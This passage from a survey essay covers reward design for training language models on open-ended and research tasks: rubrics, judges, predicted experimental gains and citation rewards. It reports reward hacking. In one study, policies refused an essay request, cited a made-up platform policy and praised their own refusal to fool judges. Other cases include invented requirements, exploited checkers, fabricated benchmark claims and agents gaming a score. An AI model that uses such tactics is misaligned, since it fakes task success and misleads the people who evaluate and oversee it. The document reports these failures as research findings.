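The smallest change to rule-based checking is to keep the reference answer but have a language model compare the policy's answer with it. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a physics question whose reference answer is 4.9 J. A rule-based checker rejects the answer "4.9 N·m", even though it is correct because a newton-metre of work is a joule. *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 60.3% of the reference answers in a set of real mathematics exams were single values or expressions that a rule could check fairly easily. Across many subjects, the figure was 45.4%.

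Su and colleagues took 638,000 college exam questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law, economics and psychology, and removed the multiple-choice options so that the policy had to write an answer. Their verifier is a language model that reads the question, the last step of the policy's answer and the reference answer, then decides whether the two answers match. The reward can be 1 or 0 or, to reflect uncertainty, the probability the verifier assigns to a match. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely on these decisions, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. To check answers with less compute, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on 160,000 of Qwen2.5-72B's decisions.

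Before training, a 7-billion-parameter policy answered 15.0% of the test questions correctly. Training raised this to 24.2% when the reward came from a rule that checked whether the answer contained the reference text, and to 31.2% when it came from the small verifier's probabilities. In the humanities, accuracy rose from 15.2% to 35.6%. In separate runs, increasing the number of training questions from 20,000 to 100,000 raised the score with the verifier from 30.8% to 35.0% but lowered the score with the rule from 26.2% to 16.9%. However, the small verifier had learned from the larger Qwen model, which also graded the test.

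Ma and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. They collected 230,000 questions from the web and trained a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. Their verifier accepted 78.7% of the answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, while a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2%. Yet after 120 training steps, the policy trained with the verifier scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and the one trained with the rule scored 58.1%. In mathematics, the two policies' scores differed by 0.4 points. This fits the earlier evidence that rejecting correct answers mostly slows learning. The tests also differed, since Su and colleagues asked for free-form answers while Ma and colleagues relied heavily on multiple-choice tests, where a policy gains little from learning to phrase an answer well.

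The method can be used in any subject that has exams. Training on the web questions raised one small model's score on MMLU-Pro's philosophy questions from a third to nearly a half, about as large a gain as in mathematics. But exam questions in philosophy have agreed answers, because they ask things like what Kant held or whether an inference is valid. Philosophers do research on questions like whether Kant was right, which have no reference answer.

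A reference can also guide training on longer responses that nobody expects to match it. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had a language model pick out the key points of a good response and a few keywords for each point. During training, a program that needs very little compute checks how many of the keywords appear in a new response and in what order, then averages the result with simple checks on style, such as length and formatting. However, a response that used the same keywords to deny every key point would get full marks for content.

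### Scoring answers against a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria, like the marking scheme for an essay. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using a reference answer as a guide. A judge model then decides whether a response meets each item. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets item $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the item's weight, the reward is

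$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Essential rubric items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Items that warn of a pitfall have a weight of 0.9, which a response earns by avoiding the mistake. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better than adding up the weighted items.

To find out where the benefit comes from, the team trained models on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that comes with rubrics written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others:

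| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Judge uses the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone improves results by about 8 points over a bare mark, and the two together improve them by 12. HealthBench favours rubrics to some extent because it scores responses with them. On GPQA, whose multiple-choice questions need no rubric, the method's relative advantage over bare marks was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

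#### A rubric for a research argument

Medical advice suits a checklist because doctors largely know in advance what a good reply has to contain. Arguments are harder to grade this way. Suppose the model being trained writes two answers to a prompt that asks it to argue for or against choosing a country's parliament by lottery instead of by election.

Answer A supports the lottery. The members would resemble the population, and they wouldn't need to raise money for campaigns. Ancient Athens filled many offices by lot. Critics may object that ordinary citizens lack expertise, but officials could advise them. The answer includes the caveat that nobody knows how well this would work in a modern state.

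Answer B contains a single argument against the lottery, which is that power would probably pass to permanent officials. Members with no experience would depend on the officials for advice, and voters couldn't punish members who followed bad advice, because the members would never stand for election. The answer also includes an objection, that elected members rely on officials too, and a reply, that parties keep experienced members who can challenge the officials.

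| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a clear position | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Gives at least two reasons for it | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Raises an objection and replies to it | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Mentions a real case | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Avoids presenting guesses as facts | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | | **3.9/3.9 = 1.00** | **2.6/3.9 = 0.67** |

Answer A meets every item but is still poor. Its points are the ones most people would think of first, and its reply to the objection creates the problem that Answer B identifies. If these two answers formed a group in GRPO, A would get an advantage of +1 and B would get −1, so training would make answers like A more likely.

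Adding another essential item, "considers who would control the officials", would narrow the gap to 0.80 against 0.73 without reversing it, and the rubric's author would have to think of the problem first. Rubrics can therefore train a policy to cover considerations that experts already know about, but a new and decisive consideration gets no credit unless the judge is free to give it. A judge that gives one overall mark might give that credit if it can recognise a good argument.

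*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses part of the problem by having a model research the question before it writes the rubric. The model is instructed to identify the core facts, the main competing viewpoints and the difference between superficial and expert-level insight. That should produce a better rubric for the lottery question, since political theorists have written about it at length. It would help less with a question that nobody has examined yet.

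#### Adding criteria one at a time

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, measured the gap between meeting a criterion and doing good work. They trained models to write stories and rewarded each model for a single criterion, such as a coherent plot. The stories kept improving on that criterion over 200 training steps, but their overall quality improved for about 100 steps and then declined.

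Their method therefore starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest. The judge, a frozen copy of the model from before training, compares the policy's stories in pairs. A story's reward on each criterion is the share of the other stories in its group that it beats. A model can train on its own judgements if it recognises good stories more reliably than it writes them. The team checked this by having untrained models choose the best of several of their own stories. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from.

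Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is the best evidence in this area that training against a judge model can produce work that people prefer. The judge models used for testing were less consistent. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons but gave them an average rubric score of 40.0, compared with 40.8 for the original model's.

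The method also worked on HealthBench, where it used the same 13 general criteria for every conversation. The score rose by 14.6%, compared with 13.5% when each conversation had its own rubric. Gunjal and colleagues had found that a fixed rubric did badly and concluded that each prompt needs its own. Their rubric contained very generic items, such as whether a response was concise, while Motwani and colleagues derived theirs from HealthBench's own rubrics. Introducing the criteria gradually also helped, since using a fixed rubric all at once raised the score by only 8.3%.

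Comparing answers in pairs mattered much more for stories than for health advice. Motwani and colleagues think this is because a judge can tell fairly reliably whether a reply lists all the side effects of a treatment, but has no natural scale for rating how clear a story's plot structure is. Research arguments are probably like stories in this respect.

Developers can combine rubrics and verifiers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study that used verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions. The mixture worked better than either type of reward alone.

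### Using a model's probabilities as the score

Some methods use no judge and compute the reward from the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. RLPR, which Jiang and colleagues included in their comparisons, rewards the policy for assigning a high probability to the reference answer. Reasoning that leads towards the reference should make it easier to predict. This method still requires a reference answer, but no one has to decide whether two differently worded answers match.

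*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) removes the reference too. The policy writes a response, and a second model from a different family assigns a probability to each token. The reward for a token is the logarithm of that probability, so more probable text scores higher. In one of the paper's examples, a thoughtful answer has an average surprise (the negative of this logarithm) of 0.6 per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 55%, and an empty answer has 3.4, or about 3%.

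The mathematics shows what such a reward encourages. If $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_\phi$ is the second model, the average reward for a whole response is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_\phi\big] - H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$, the entropy, measures how varied the policy's answers are. The policy can raise its reward by becoming more like the second model or by becoming less varied. The method is thus a form of imitation, and it makes sense only if the second model is better at the task.

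Gorbett and Shirazi trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on open-ended requests. When the original model had not finished post-training, judge models chose the trained version over it in 55% to 71% of comparisons. For two models that had already been trained to follow instructions, the win rates were 52.5% and 53.3%. With 805 prompts, those rates are hard to distinguish from a tie. A control run that used a second model with random weights still produced a win rate of 55.8%, so part of the improvement did not depend on the second model's training.

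The main problem with using a second model to score research is that a model trained on the accepted view would tend to give new ideas low scores because they are surprising.

Jiang and colleagues compared several of these rewards directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same 10,000 prompts each time and averaged its scores on five tests of open-ended responses and instruction following:

| Training | Average score |
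|---|---|
| None | 11.6 |
| Random rewards | 12.6 |
| Imitating the reference responses | 36.3 |
| Probability of the reference (RLPR) | 36.7 |
| Judge model with a rubric | 37.2 |
| Reward model | 37.3 |
| Keywords and style checks | 39.8 |

Random rewards barely help here, unlike in mathematics, so the other gains come from what the training rewarded. But plain imitation accounts for most of the improvement, and the choice of reward adds at most 3.5 points. The team's own method scored highest, and every run started from a model that had not yet been trained to answer requests, which left imitation a lot of room to improve it.

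### Adding human examples to a verifier

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use human examples to train some of the qualities that a verifier ignores. Alongside the policy they train a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell human answers from the policy's. The reward is

$$R = V(x,y)\cdot D(x,y)$$

where $V$ is the verifier's 1 or 0 and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it. A correct answer that looks human might earn 0.8, a correct one that looks odd 0.1, and a wrong one earns nothing however human it looks. The discriminator keeps learning throughout, so a trick that fools it once is unlikely to work for long.

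The team first tried this on fixing bugs in short programs, where people usually change as little as possible. A policy trained only with the unit tests learned to rewrite the whole program, despite instructions not to. With the combined reward, the policy made small changes like a human programmer's, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with the tests alone. Training with the discriminator alone kept the changes small but didn't improve accuracy.

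Stories have no verifier, so the team trained the policy using a judge model that compared each story with a human-written one. GPT-5.5, which was not used in training, rated the policy's stories above the human ones 2% of the time before training and 22% afterwards. Stories as good as the human ones would win half the time. After training, the policy's stories also varied more in features such as genre and tone than those from a policy trained with the judge alone.

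The discriminator can even compensate for a faulty verifier. On an arithmetic task with a deliberate flaw in the checker, ordinary RLVR learned to exploit the flaw, while the combined reward raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. The discriminator helps here because an exploit looks nothing like a person's solution. But people write plenty of weak arguments, so a discriminator that checks only whether a person could have written the text has no basis for penalizing Answer A about the lottery.

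### Policies that learn what the judge likes

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, set up an experiment to observe policies learning to exploit a judge. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of its scores, which were on a scale of 0 to 9. The small judges then provided the reward for training three policies, and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

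Some of the judges gave a score without reasoning first. Most policies trained with them eventually got the maximum of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose for a while and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Penalizing the policy for drifting from the original model didn't prevent it, and neither did giving the judge a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt.

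Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned to trick gpt-oss-120b into giving them high scores. Their scores rose slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps, which made reasoning judges seem to solve the problem until the researchers read the responses. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits for success, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing a platform policy. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, added a note saying that the refusal was correct, and made up a platform policy forbidding essays of exactly this kind. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the roughly 100 responses they inspected. gpt-oss-120b still gave high scores after they rewrote its instructions to warn about the trick.

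The trick also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge they used for Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. On creative writing, this policy won 89.6% of its comparisons, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared responses in pairs, learned to add invented requirements to the user's request and then praise its own response for meeting them. This tactic won it 90.8% of comparisons on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult requests, almost level with OpenAI's o3.

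As with verifiers, measuring a judge's accuracy beforehand would not have revealed the danger. Two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges scored 85.9 and 85.1 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect agreement. Of these two, only the first, which had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, produced policies that earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b. The judge with a rubric agreed more closely than either, at 89.7, but its policies still went wrong.

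Training against a judge can still produce work that people prefer, as it did with the stories from Motwani and colleagues' model. Their use of paired comparisons can't fully explain this, since Liu and colleagues' policies also exploited a judge that used them. Motwani and colleagues also changed the criteria every 100 steps, which may have left their policy too little time to perfect a way to exploit them. The choice of model may also matter, since their main experiments used Qwen, and Liu and colleagues' two Qwen policies scored lower on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy. In both studies, people found out what had happened only by reading the responses. A refusal to write an essay is easy to spot that way, but plausible, subtly wrong research arguments would be much harder to catch.

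### Use in released models and in research

At least one company has used such rewards to train a released model. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes reinforcement learning that combines verifiable rewards with a "self-critique rubric reward". According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the report, verifiers handle mathematics, code and logic puzzles. On subjective tasks such as creative writing, the model compares pairs of answers using internal rubrics, much as in Motwani and colleagues' later method. We can't tell from the model's scores how much the rubric reward contributed, because the model also learned from verifiers.

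OpenAI has said less about its methods but expects them to work. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, an edited interview from about March 2026, Jakub Pachocki was asked whether medicine, law and finance would see improvements like those in mathematics and code. He said he definitely expected them to, and that OpenAI had seen "very encouraging signs" in scaling reinforcement learning to more general domains. He gave no figures and didn't describe the reward.

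He also argued that open-ended tasks and very long tasks are difficult for the same reason. Someone who needs a year to solve a mathematics problem with a clear answer still faces an open-ended question about what to do on the first day. A model therefore has to learn to judge partial progress. If he is right, long tasks with a checkable result could train some research judgement without a rubric, because good early decisions would lead to success more often. The signal would be weak, though, because one reward at the end of a year's work has to cover thousands of decisions, and a developer can't run many such projects to average out the luck.

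So far, these methods have been tried mainly on the more structured parts of research. Su and colleagues and Ma and colleagues trained models to answer exam questions, and Gunjal and colleagues trained them to explain medical and scientific answers. Motwani and colleagues cite two projects that go further. One uses rubric rewards to train models to plan research (Goel and colleagues, 2025), and the other uses them to train models for "deep research", which means finding sources and writing a report on them. Motwani and colleagues propose extending their own method to such work by training in stages, with separate criteria for the sources, the synthesis and the final report, so that a model doesn't have to learn everything from one score at the end.

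In all of this work, as in ordinary RLVR, someone other than the model chooses the question. None of these experiments rewarded a model for noticing that an accepted argument fails, and a rubric for that would have to describe the flaw before anyone had found it. When a research plan leads to an experiment, the reward could instead be based on the result, which can show whether the idea was good.

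## Experimental results as a reward for research proposals

An engineer who wants a language model to learn better has hundreds of things to try, such as a different learning rate, a new attention layout or an extra training objective. Choosing among them takes research judgement, but here an experiment can score the choice, because the engineer can train the model with and without the change and compare the results. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, turned that comparison into a reward. Their method, LM2LM, trains Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to the training of small language models. The policy reads a description of the model, its standard training recipe and up to eight earlier results, then writes a proposal. Its quality is the gain

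$$g = b - \ell$$

where $b$ is the model's validation loss under the standard recipe and $\ell$ is the loss with the change. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on, so a positive gain is an improvement.

### Predicting most results instead of measuring them

Running every proposal would be very expensive. A typical reinforcement learning run has 100 updates, each with 32 situations and 8 proposals for each situation, so it needs

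$$100 \times 32 \times 8 = 25{,}600$$

evaluations. Training a model with 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 GPU-hours, which brings the total to about 1.15 million GPU-hours and more than $16 million. That model is one of the larger ones in the study. The experiments that Lin and colleagues actually ran averaged about 14 GPU-hours, but even at that price the rewards would have cost nearly $5 million.

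LM2LM therefore gets its rewards from a second model, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, which predicts the gain from each proposal. The team never trains this predictor. It learns from its prompt, which at first contains the records of 100 real experiments, each with the change and the measured gain. The reward is the predicted gain $\hat g$, divided by a typical gain for that task, $\tau$, and limited to a fixed range:

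$$r = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\hat g}{\tau},\,-6,\,6\right)$$

Proposals that can't be implemented get the lowest reward. Repeated proposals rank below all new ones, and unusual proposals earn a small bonus.

The records make such predictions much more accurate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gathered 2,653 real experiments and had Claude Opus 5 predict the results of changes it had no records of. They compared the predicted and measured rankings using Spearman correlation, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across five kinds of experiment, records from the same kind raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test, records from other models' experiments raised it by less, from 0.63 to 0.73. The team also compared 13 language models as predictors on one set of experiments, and the weakest model with records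 did better than the strongest without them.

### Correcting the predictor

A predictor that is accurate at the start can become unreliable as the policy changes what it proposes. Lin and colleagues therefore paused training three times, each time running about 33 of the proposals that the predictor rated highest and adding the measured results to the predictor's prompt. Together with the original 100, this made 200 experiments for a training run with nearly 25,000 proposals. The predictions and experiments cost about $40,000, and the reinforcement learning cost another $16,000.

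To test the effect of the corrections, the team trained another policy with a predictor that used only its original 100 records. After 16 steps, this predictor ranked 72% of pairs of the policy's proposals correctly. After 128 steps, it ranked only 37% correctly, below the 50% expected by chance. The predictor that received new results, including a fourth batch in this longer run, still ranked 61% correctly.

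Accuracy probably fell below chance because the training had selected for the predictor's mistakes. One proposal changed how many tokens a model called NanoChat processes before each weight update, a change the original records didn't cover. The predictor gave it a reward of about +1, but its real effect corresponded to about −1.5. Without corrections, the share of NanoChat proposals that included the change rose from about 30% to 79% by step 64. In LM2LM, the first correction tested seven of these proposals. Five made the model worse, and the share fell to 8%. Policies learned to exploit the faulty arithmetic verifiers in the same way.

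Running the highest-rated proposals helps catch errors that training would otherwise reinforce. When the team ran randomly chosen proposals instead, the average gain on new tasks fell from 17.06 to 10.84. One of the random experiments replaced part of a model's attention mechanism and happened to work well on that task. The predictor then began to rate this change highly, and 53% of the policy's proposals for new tasks in the same model family included it, even though it usually did harm on those tasks.

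### Results on new training tasks

Lin and colleagues tested the policy on models and training budgets that were not used in its training, and ran every proposal as an actual experiment. They used 60 situations with autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time, and 18 with diffusion models, which fill in masked text over several passes. Each proposer made four proposals per situation. In the table, gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte of text for autoregressive models and hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models, so the two columns aren't comparable. A harmful proposal is one that raised the loss.

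| Proposer | Autoregressive: average gain | Autoregressive: best of four | Autoregressive: harmful | Diffusion: average gain | Diffusion: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.94 | 11.39 | 70.4% | −4.18 | 59.7% |
| Same model with 300 records in its prompt | 4.04 | 16.54 | 40.8% | 4.03 | 13.9% |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.51 | 8.79 | 52.5% | 1.98 | 38.9% |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 records in its prompt | 6.15 | 11.27 | 29.6% | 4.94 | 0.0% |
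| Qwen trained to imitate 300 past proposals | −12.19 | 5.51 | 71.5% | −3.09 | 54.2% |
| LM2LM | 17.06 | 23.40 | 39.2% | 7.10 | 7.6% |

A gain of 17.06 lowers the loss by about 1.3%. LM2LM's proposals for autoregressive models were harmful 39% of the time, but an engineer can discard a change that fails, so a bad proposal wastes only the computing power needed to test it. The best of four proposals is therefore the more useful measure for someone with enough money to test all four.

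LM2LM's advantage over GPT-6-sol is less general than the averages make it look. About four-fifths of LM2LM's total gain came from the 12 of 60 autoregressive situations that used Qwen3 models. Without them, LM2LM averaged 4.42 and GPT-6-sol 3.09. On NanoChat, LM2LM's proposals raised the loss slightly on average, though no proposer found much to improve there. LM2LM beat GPT-6-sol in 57% of situations, and in only 52% when GPT-6-sol had the records.

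The gains on Qwen3 models don't seem to depend on Qwen3 training data. When the team removed all Qwen3 tasks and records from training, LM2LM still averaged 53.72 on these models, against 21.63 for GPT-6-sol with records from the other families.

GPT-6-sol supplied the predictions used to train the policy, but the policy ended up making better proposals than GPT-6-sol. Recognising a good candidate may be easier than producing one, as with the story-writing models that learned from their own comparisons. If so, a developer might get some of the benefit without training the policy, by generating many proposals and running only those the predictor rates highest. Lin and colleagues didn't test this as a baseline, so it isn't clear how much reinforcement learning added beyond this kind of selection.

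The policy also had a fairly fixed set of options. For autoregressive models, a library of 40 known mechanisms defined which settings the policy could change. It could combine mechanisms, pick numerical values and invent variants of some settings, but it couldn't change the model's size, the training data, the training budget or the evaluation.

### Training on real runs

In 2025, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* suggested using measured or predicted results as rewards for research ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) used measured results in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. They built a system that turns a written idea into code and runs it, then trained Qwen3-30B with the results as rewards. The model's two tasks were to improve the pretraining of a small language model and to improve GRPO for a small mathematics model. Running one round of pretraining ideas could occupy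 1,024 GPUs.

On the GRPO task, the average accuracy from the policy's ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, but the best idea in each round didn't improve. The final average was still below the 48.0% that unmodified GRPO achieved, partly because ideas whose code failed scored zero. If working ideas averaged about 45%, as they did for other models in the same paper, the whole rise could have come from the share of ideas that worked growing from roughly 56% to 76%, so the policy may have learned mainly to propose ideas that were easy to code.

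On the pretraining task, two simple changes, swapping the type of normalisation layer and averaging the model's weights over time, made up 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 at the end. Each task had only one prompt, so the policy could earn a dependable reward by giving nearly the same answer every time. LM2LM trained on many tasks and penalised repetition, and its best proposals improved along with its average. The wider range of tasks and the repetition penalty may explain the difference, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

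Si and colleagues got better results without changing any model's weights. They showed models the results of earlier ideas and asked for new ideas. Within ten rounds, this search raised accuracy on the GRPO task to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the pretraining task, it cut the time needed to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, though the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

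Rewards based on real experiments can be hacked too. Several times during early development of the pretraining task, a proposed change to the attention mechanism let the model see the tokens it was supposed to predict. The team had to rewrite the evaluation to prevent this.

Training on real runs has worked better for engineering, where the goal is a working program. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes an agent trained on 5,758 machine-learning tasks, each with its own scoring program. Its medal average on a set of past data-science competitions rose from 39.4% before training to 60.6% after, with the same search procedure both times. On NatureBench Lite, a benchmark not based on such competitions, the share of tasks on which it matched the best known result rose from 50% to 70%.

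Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, combined the two approaches for similar engineering tasks. They ran about 10% of the groups of solutions and predicted the scores of the rest, which made training three to four times faster. They used the real scores to learn a correction for the predicted ones. This correction can shrink exaggerated scores but, unlike new records in LM2LM's prompt, it can't reverse the order of two solutions. To compensate, the method gives real runs more weight when predictions become less accurate.

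### Citations and reviews as rewards for ideas

Many research ideas can't be scored by an agreed experiment, so some teams use the research community's response instead. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, collected about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had far more citations than the other. They trained a judge model to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. They then trained a second model to propose follow-ups to recent papers, using the judge to compare its ideas in pairs and set the reward, as Motwani and colleagues did with stories.

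A panel of three other language models compared ideas from the trained 30-billion-parameter model with ideas from the original model, without anyone carrying them out. The panel rated the trained model's ideas as having more potential in 81.5% of comparisons. The figure was still 73.0% when an ordinary language model replaced the citation-trained judge during training, so most of the improvement didn't depend on citations.

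Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, trained a reward model to sort ideas into five classes by citations per year. It chose the right class 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. After reinforcement learning with this reward, a majority of three judge models rated 51.7% of the policy's ideas impactful, up from 30.7%. The judges differed widely in how many ideas they rated impactful (one went from 3.5% to 19.9%, another from 52.6% to 81.8%), so only the direction of the change is informative. In an example from the paper, the trained policy's proposal includes the claim that its design achieves state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks, although no one had built it. The judges rated that idea impactful, but not the two ideas from earlier stages of training.

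Review scores are available sooner than citations. *LDC* (2024) trained separate reward models for the novelty, feasibility and effectiveness of ideas. The novelty scores came partly from reviewers, but a language model had to supply the feasibility and effectiveness scores. *AlphaResearch* (2025) trained a model on reviewers' ratings from a leading machine-learning conference and used it to filter ideas before testing them. No published study appears to have used community votes as a reward. The closest is a test in which Tong and colleagues' judge predicted which of two papers had attracted more attention online.

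A model that learns one of these signals doesn't necessarily learn the others. Tong and colleagues reported that their best judge picked the paper with the higher review scores 88.5% of the time. But when *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge from that project on newer papers, the judge agreed with the reviewers only 51.6% of the time, barely better than chance. *IdeaReward* used research plans extracted from the papers, while Tong and colleagues used abstracts, which usually state results. If the judge relies on those results, a policy can earn a higher reward by making up results.

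### What each reward measures

| Reward | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gain | The effect of a change on one chosen number in one setting | Effects on anything else, or on larger models |
| Predicted gain | The effect that past experiments suggest | Changes unlike any in the records |
| Citations | How much other researchers took up the work | Good work on unfashionable topics |
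| Review scores | What a few experts thought of a paper when they read it | What the research later led to |

Citations are the hardest of these to interpret, because a paper can be cited for being useful, famous or wrong. *ReviewGuard* (2026) trains a model reviewer to predict citations and acknowledges that its reward may partly reflect popularity. A measured experimental gain is much more precise, but Si and colleagues warn that their best ideas may not work on larger models or other data.

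Every reward in the table also depends on a number that someone must choose before training starts, and the choice can matter even when people agree on the general aim. Si and colleagues gave each pretraining idea 25 minutes of computing time, while Lin and colleagues gave each autoregressive model a fixed number of tokens. Suppose a change lowers the loss for a given number of tokens but doubles the time needed to process each token. It would count as an improvement under Lin and colleagues' reward but might well fail under Si and colleagues', because the model would see only half as much text in the time allowed. Which reward is right depends on whether the developer is short of text or computing time, and the policy doesn't practise asking about this under either reward.

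A gain is also a poor reward for experiments meant to improve understanding. To find out why a new training method works, a researcher might remove its parts one at a time, expecting most of the resulting models to be worse. Each worse model would earn a negative reward in LM2LM, even if the experiments together showed why the method works and led to a better one. The policy learns to choose methods for reaching a given goal, which is part of research judgement, but it doesn't learn to choose the goal or to interpret a surprising result.

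Citations and reviews could serve as the reward for this kind of training in philosophy, where no experiment measures improvement. The policy would then learn which arguments philosophers tend to cite or approve of, and someone would still have to decide whether that was the right thing to reward.

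## How models perform at research with and without a measurable outcome

AI companies already give research problems to agents built on their latest models. In 2026, these agents did very well on problems where each attempt was scored. But most of the models did no better than guessing when predicting which research plans experienced researchers would prefer, even though all the plans were for ordinary experiments.

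### Training a strong model under a weak one

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong language model on data that a weaker model has labeled, with some mistakes. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this smaller problem to a team of AI agents.

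They describe the problem as outcome-gradable, because success is a number that a program can compute from the result. The number is the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{S-W}{C-W}$$

Here $W$ is the weak model's accuracy, $C$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and $S$ is the accuracy the strong model reaches with only the weak model's help. For example, if $W$ is 60% and $C$ is 80%, the PGR is 0.23 when $S$ is 64.6% and 0.97 when $S$ is 79.4%.

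The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, so a training run took less than two hours. In the main task, the strong model predicted which of two chat responses people preferred. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel. They proposed ideas, wrote the code, trained the models, analysed the results and shared their findings on a forum. They never saw the correct labels. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR.

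After five days the agents' best PGR was 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. This is good evidence that agents can do such work, but the comparison favored the agents. They worked for a combined 800 hours, about seven times as long as two people working eight hours a day for a week, and they could invent methods while the people tuned existing ones. They could also submit predictions without limit, so some of their progress may have come from fitting the test set.

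The human researchers also supplied some of the judgement by giving each agent a different, loosely worded direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and finished with a lower score. In preliminary runs, the team had Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance. This worked much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. The agents did better when they could first test an idea with a small experiment and drop it if it failed.

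Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest that if we judge taste only by results, it is debatable whether a researcher needs taste or just a diverse set of ideas. That is plausible when a trial takes two hours, but choosing well matters much more when each trial takes months and nobody can try everything.

The agents' methods did not always work on other tasks. The team applied two methods from the chat task to judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The best method worked on both. The other worked only on mathematics, because it relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

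The team also tested a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how reliable each weak label is and corrects the doubtful ones using the strong model's own predictions. It had a PGR of 0.78 in the small experiment, but on Sonnet 4 it raised the score by 0.5 points, which could have been noise. The team tried only one simple way of getting the strong model's predictions, so a better version might still work.

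The agents also gamed the score, finding several ways to raise it without solving the problem. The researchers had predicted none of these, and the agents found new ones after the researchers fixed the environment. The best method also worked on the other two datasets, so gaming can't explain all of its success. But Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded that people should test the agents' ideas on data the agents have never used.

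### Fixing ten alignment failures

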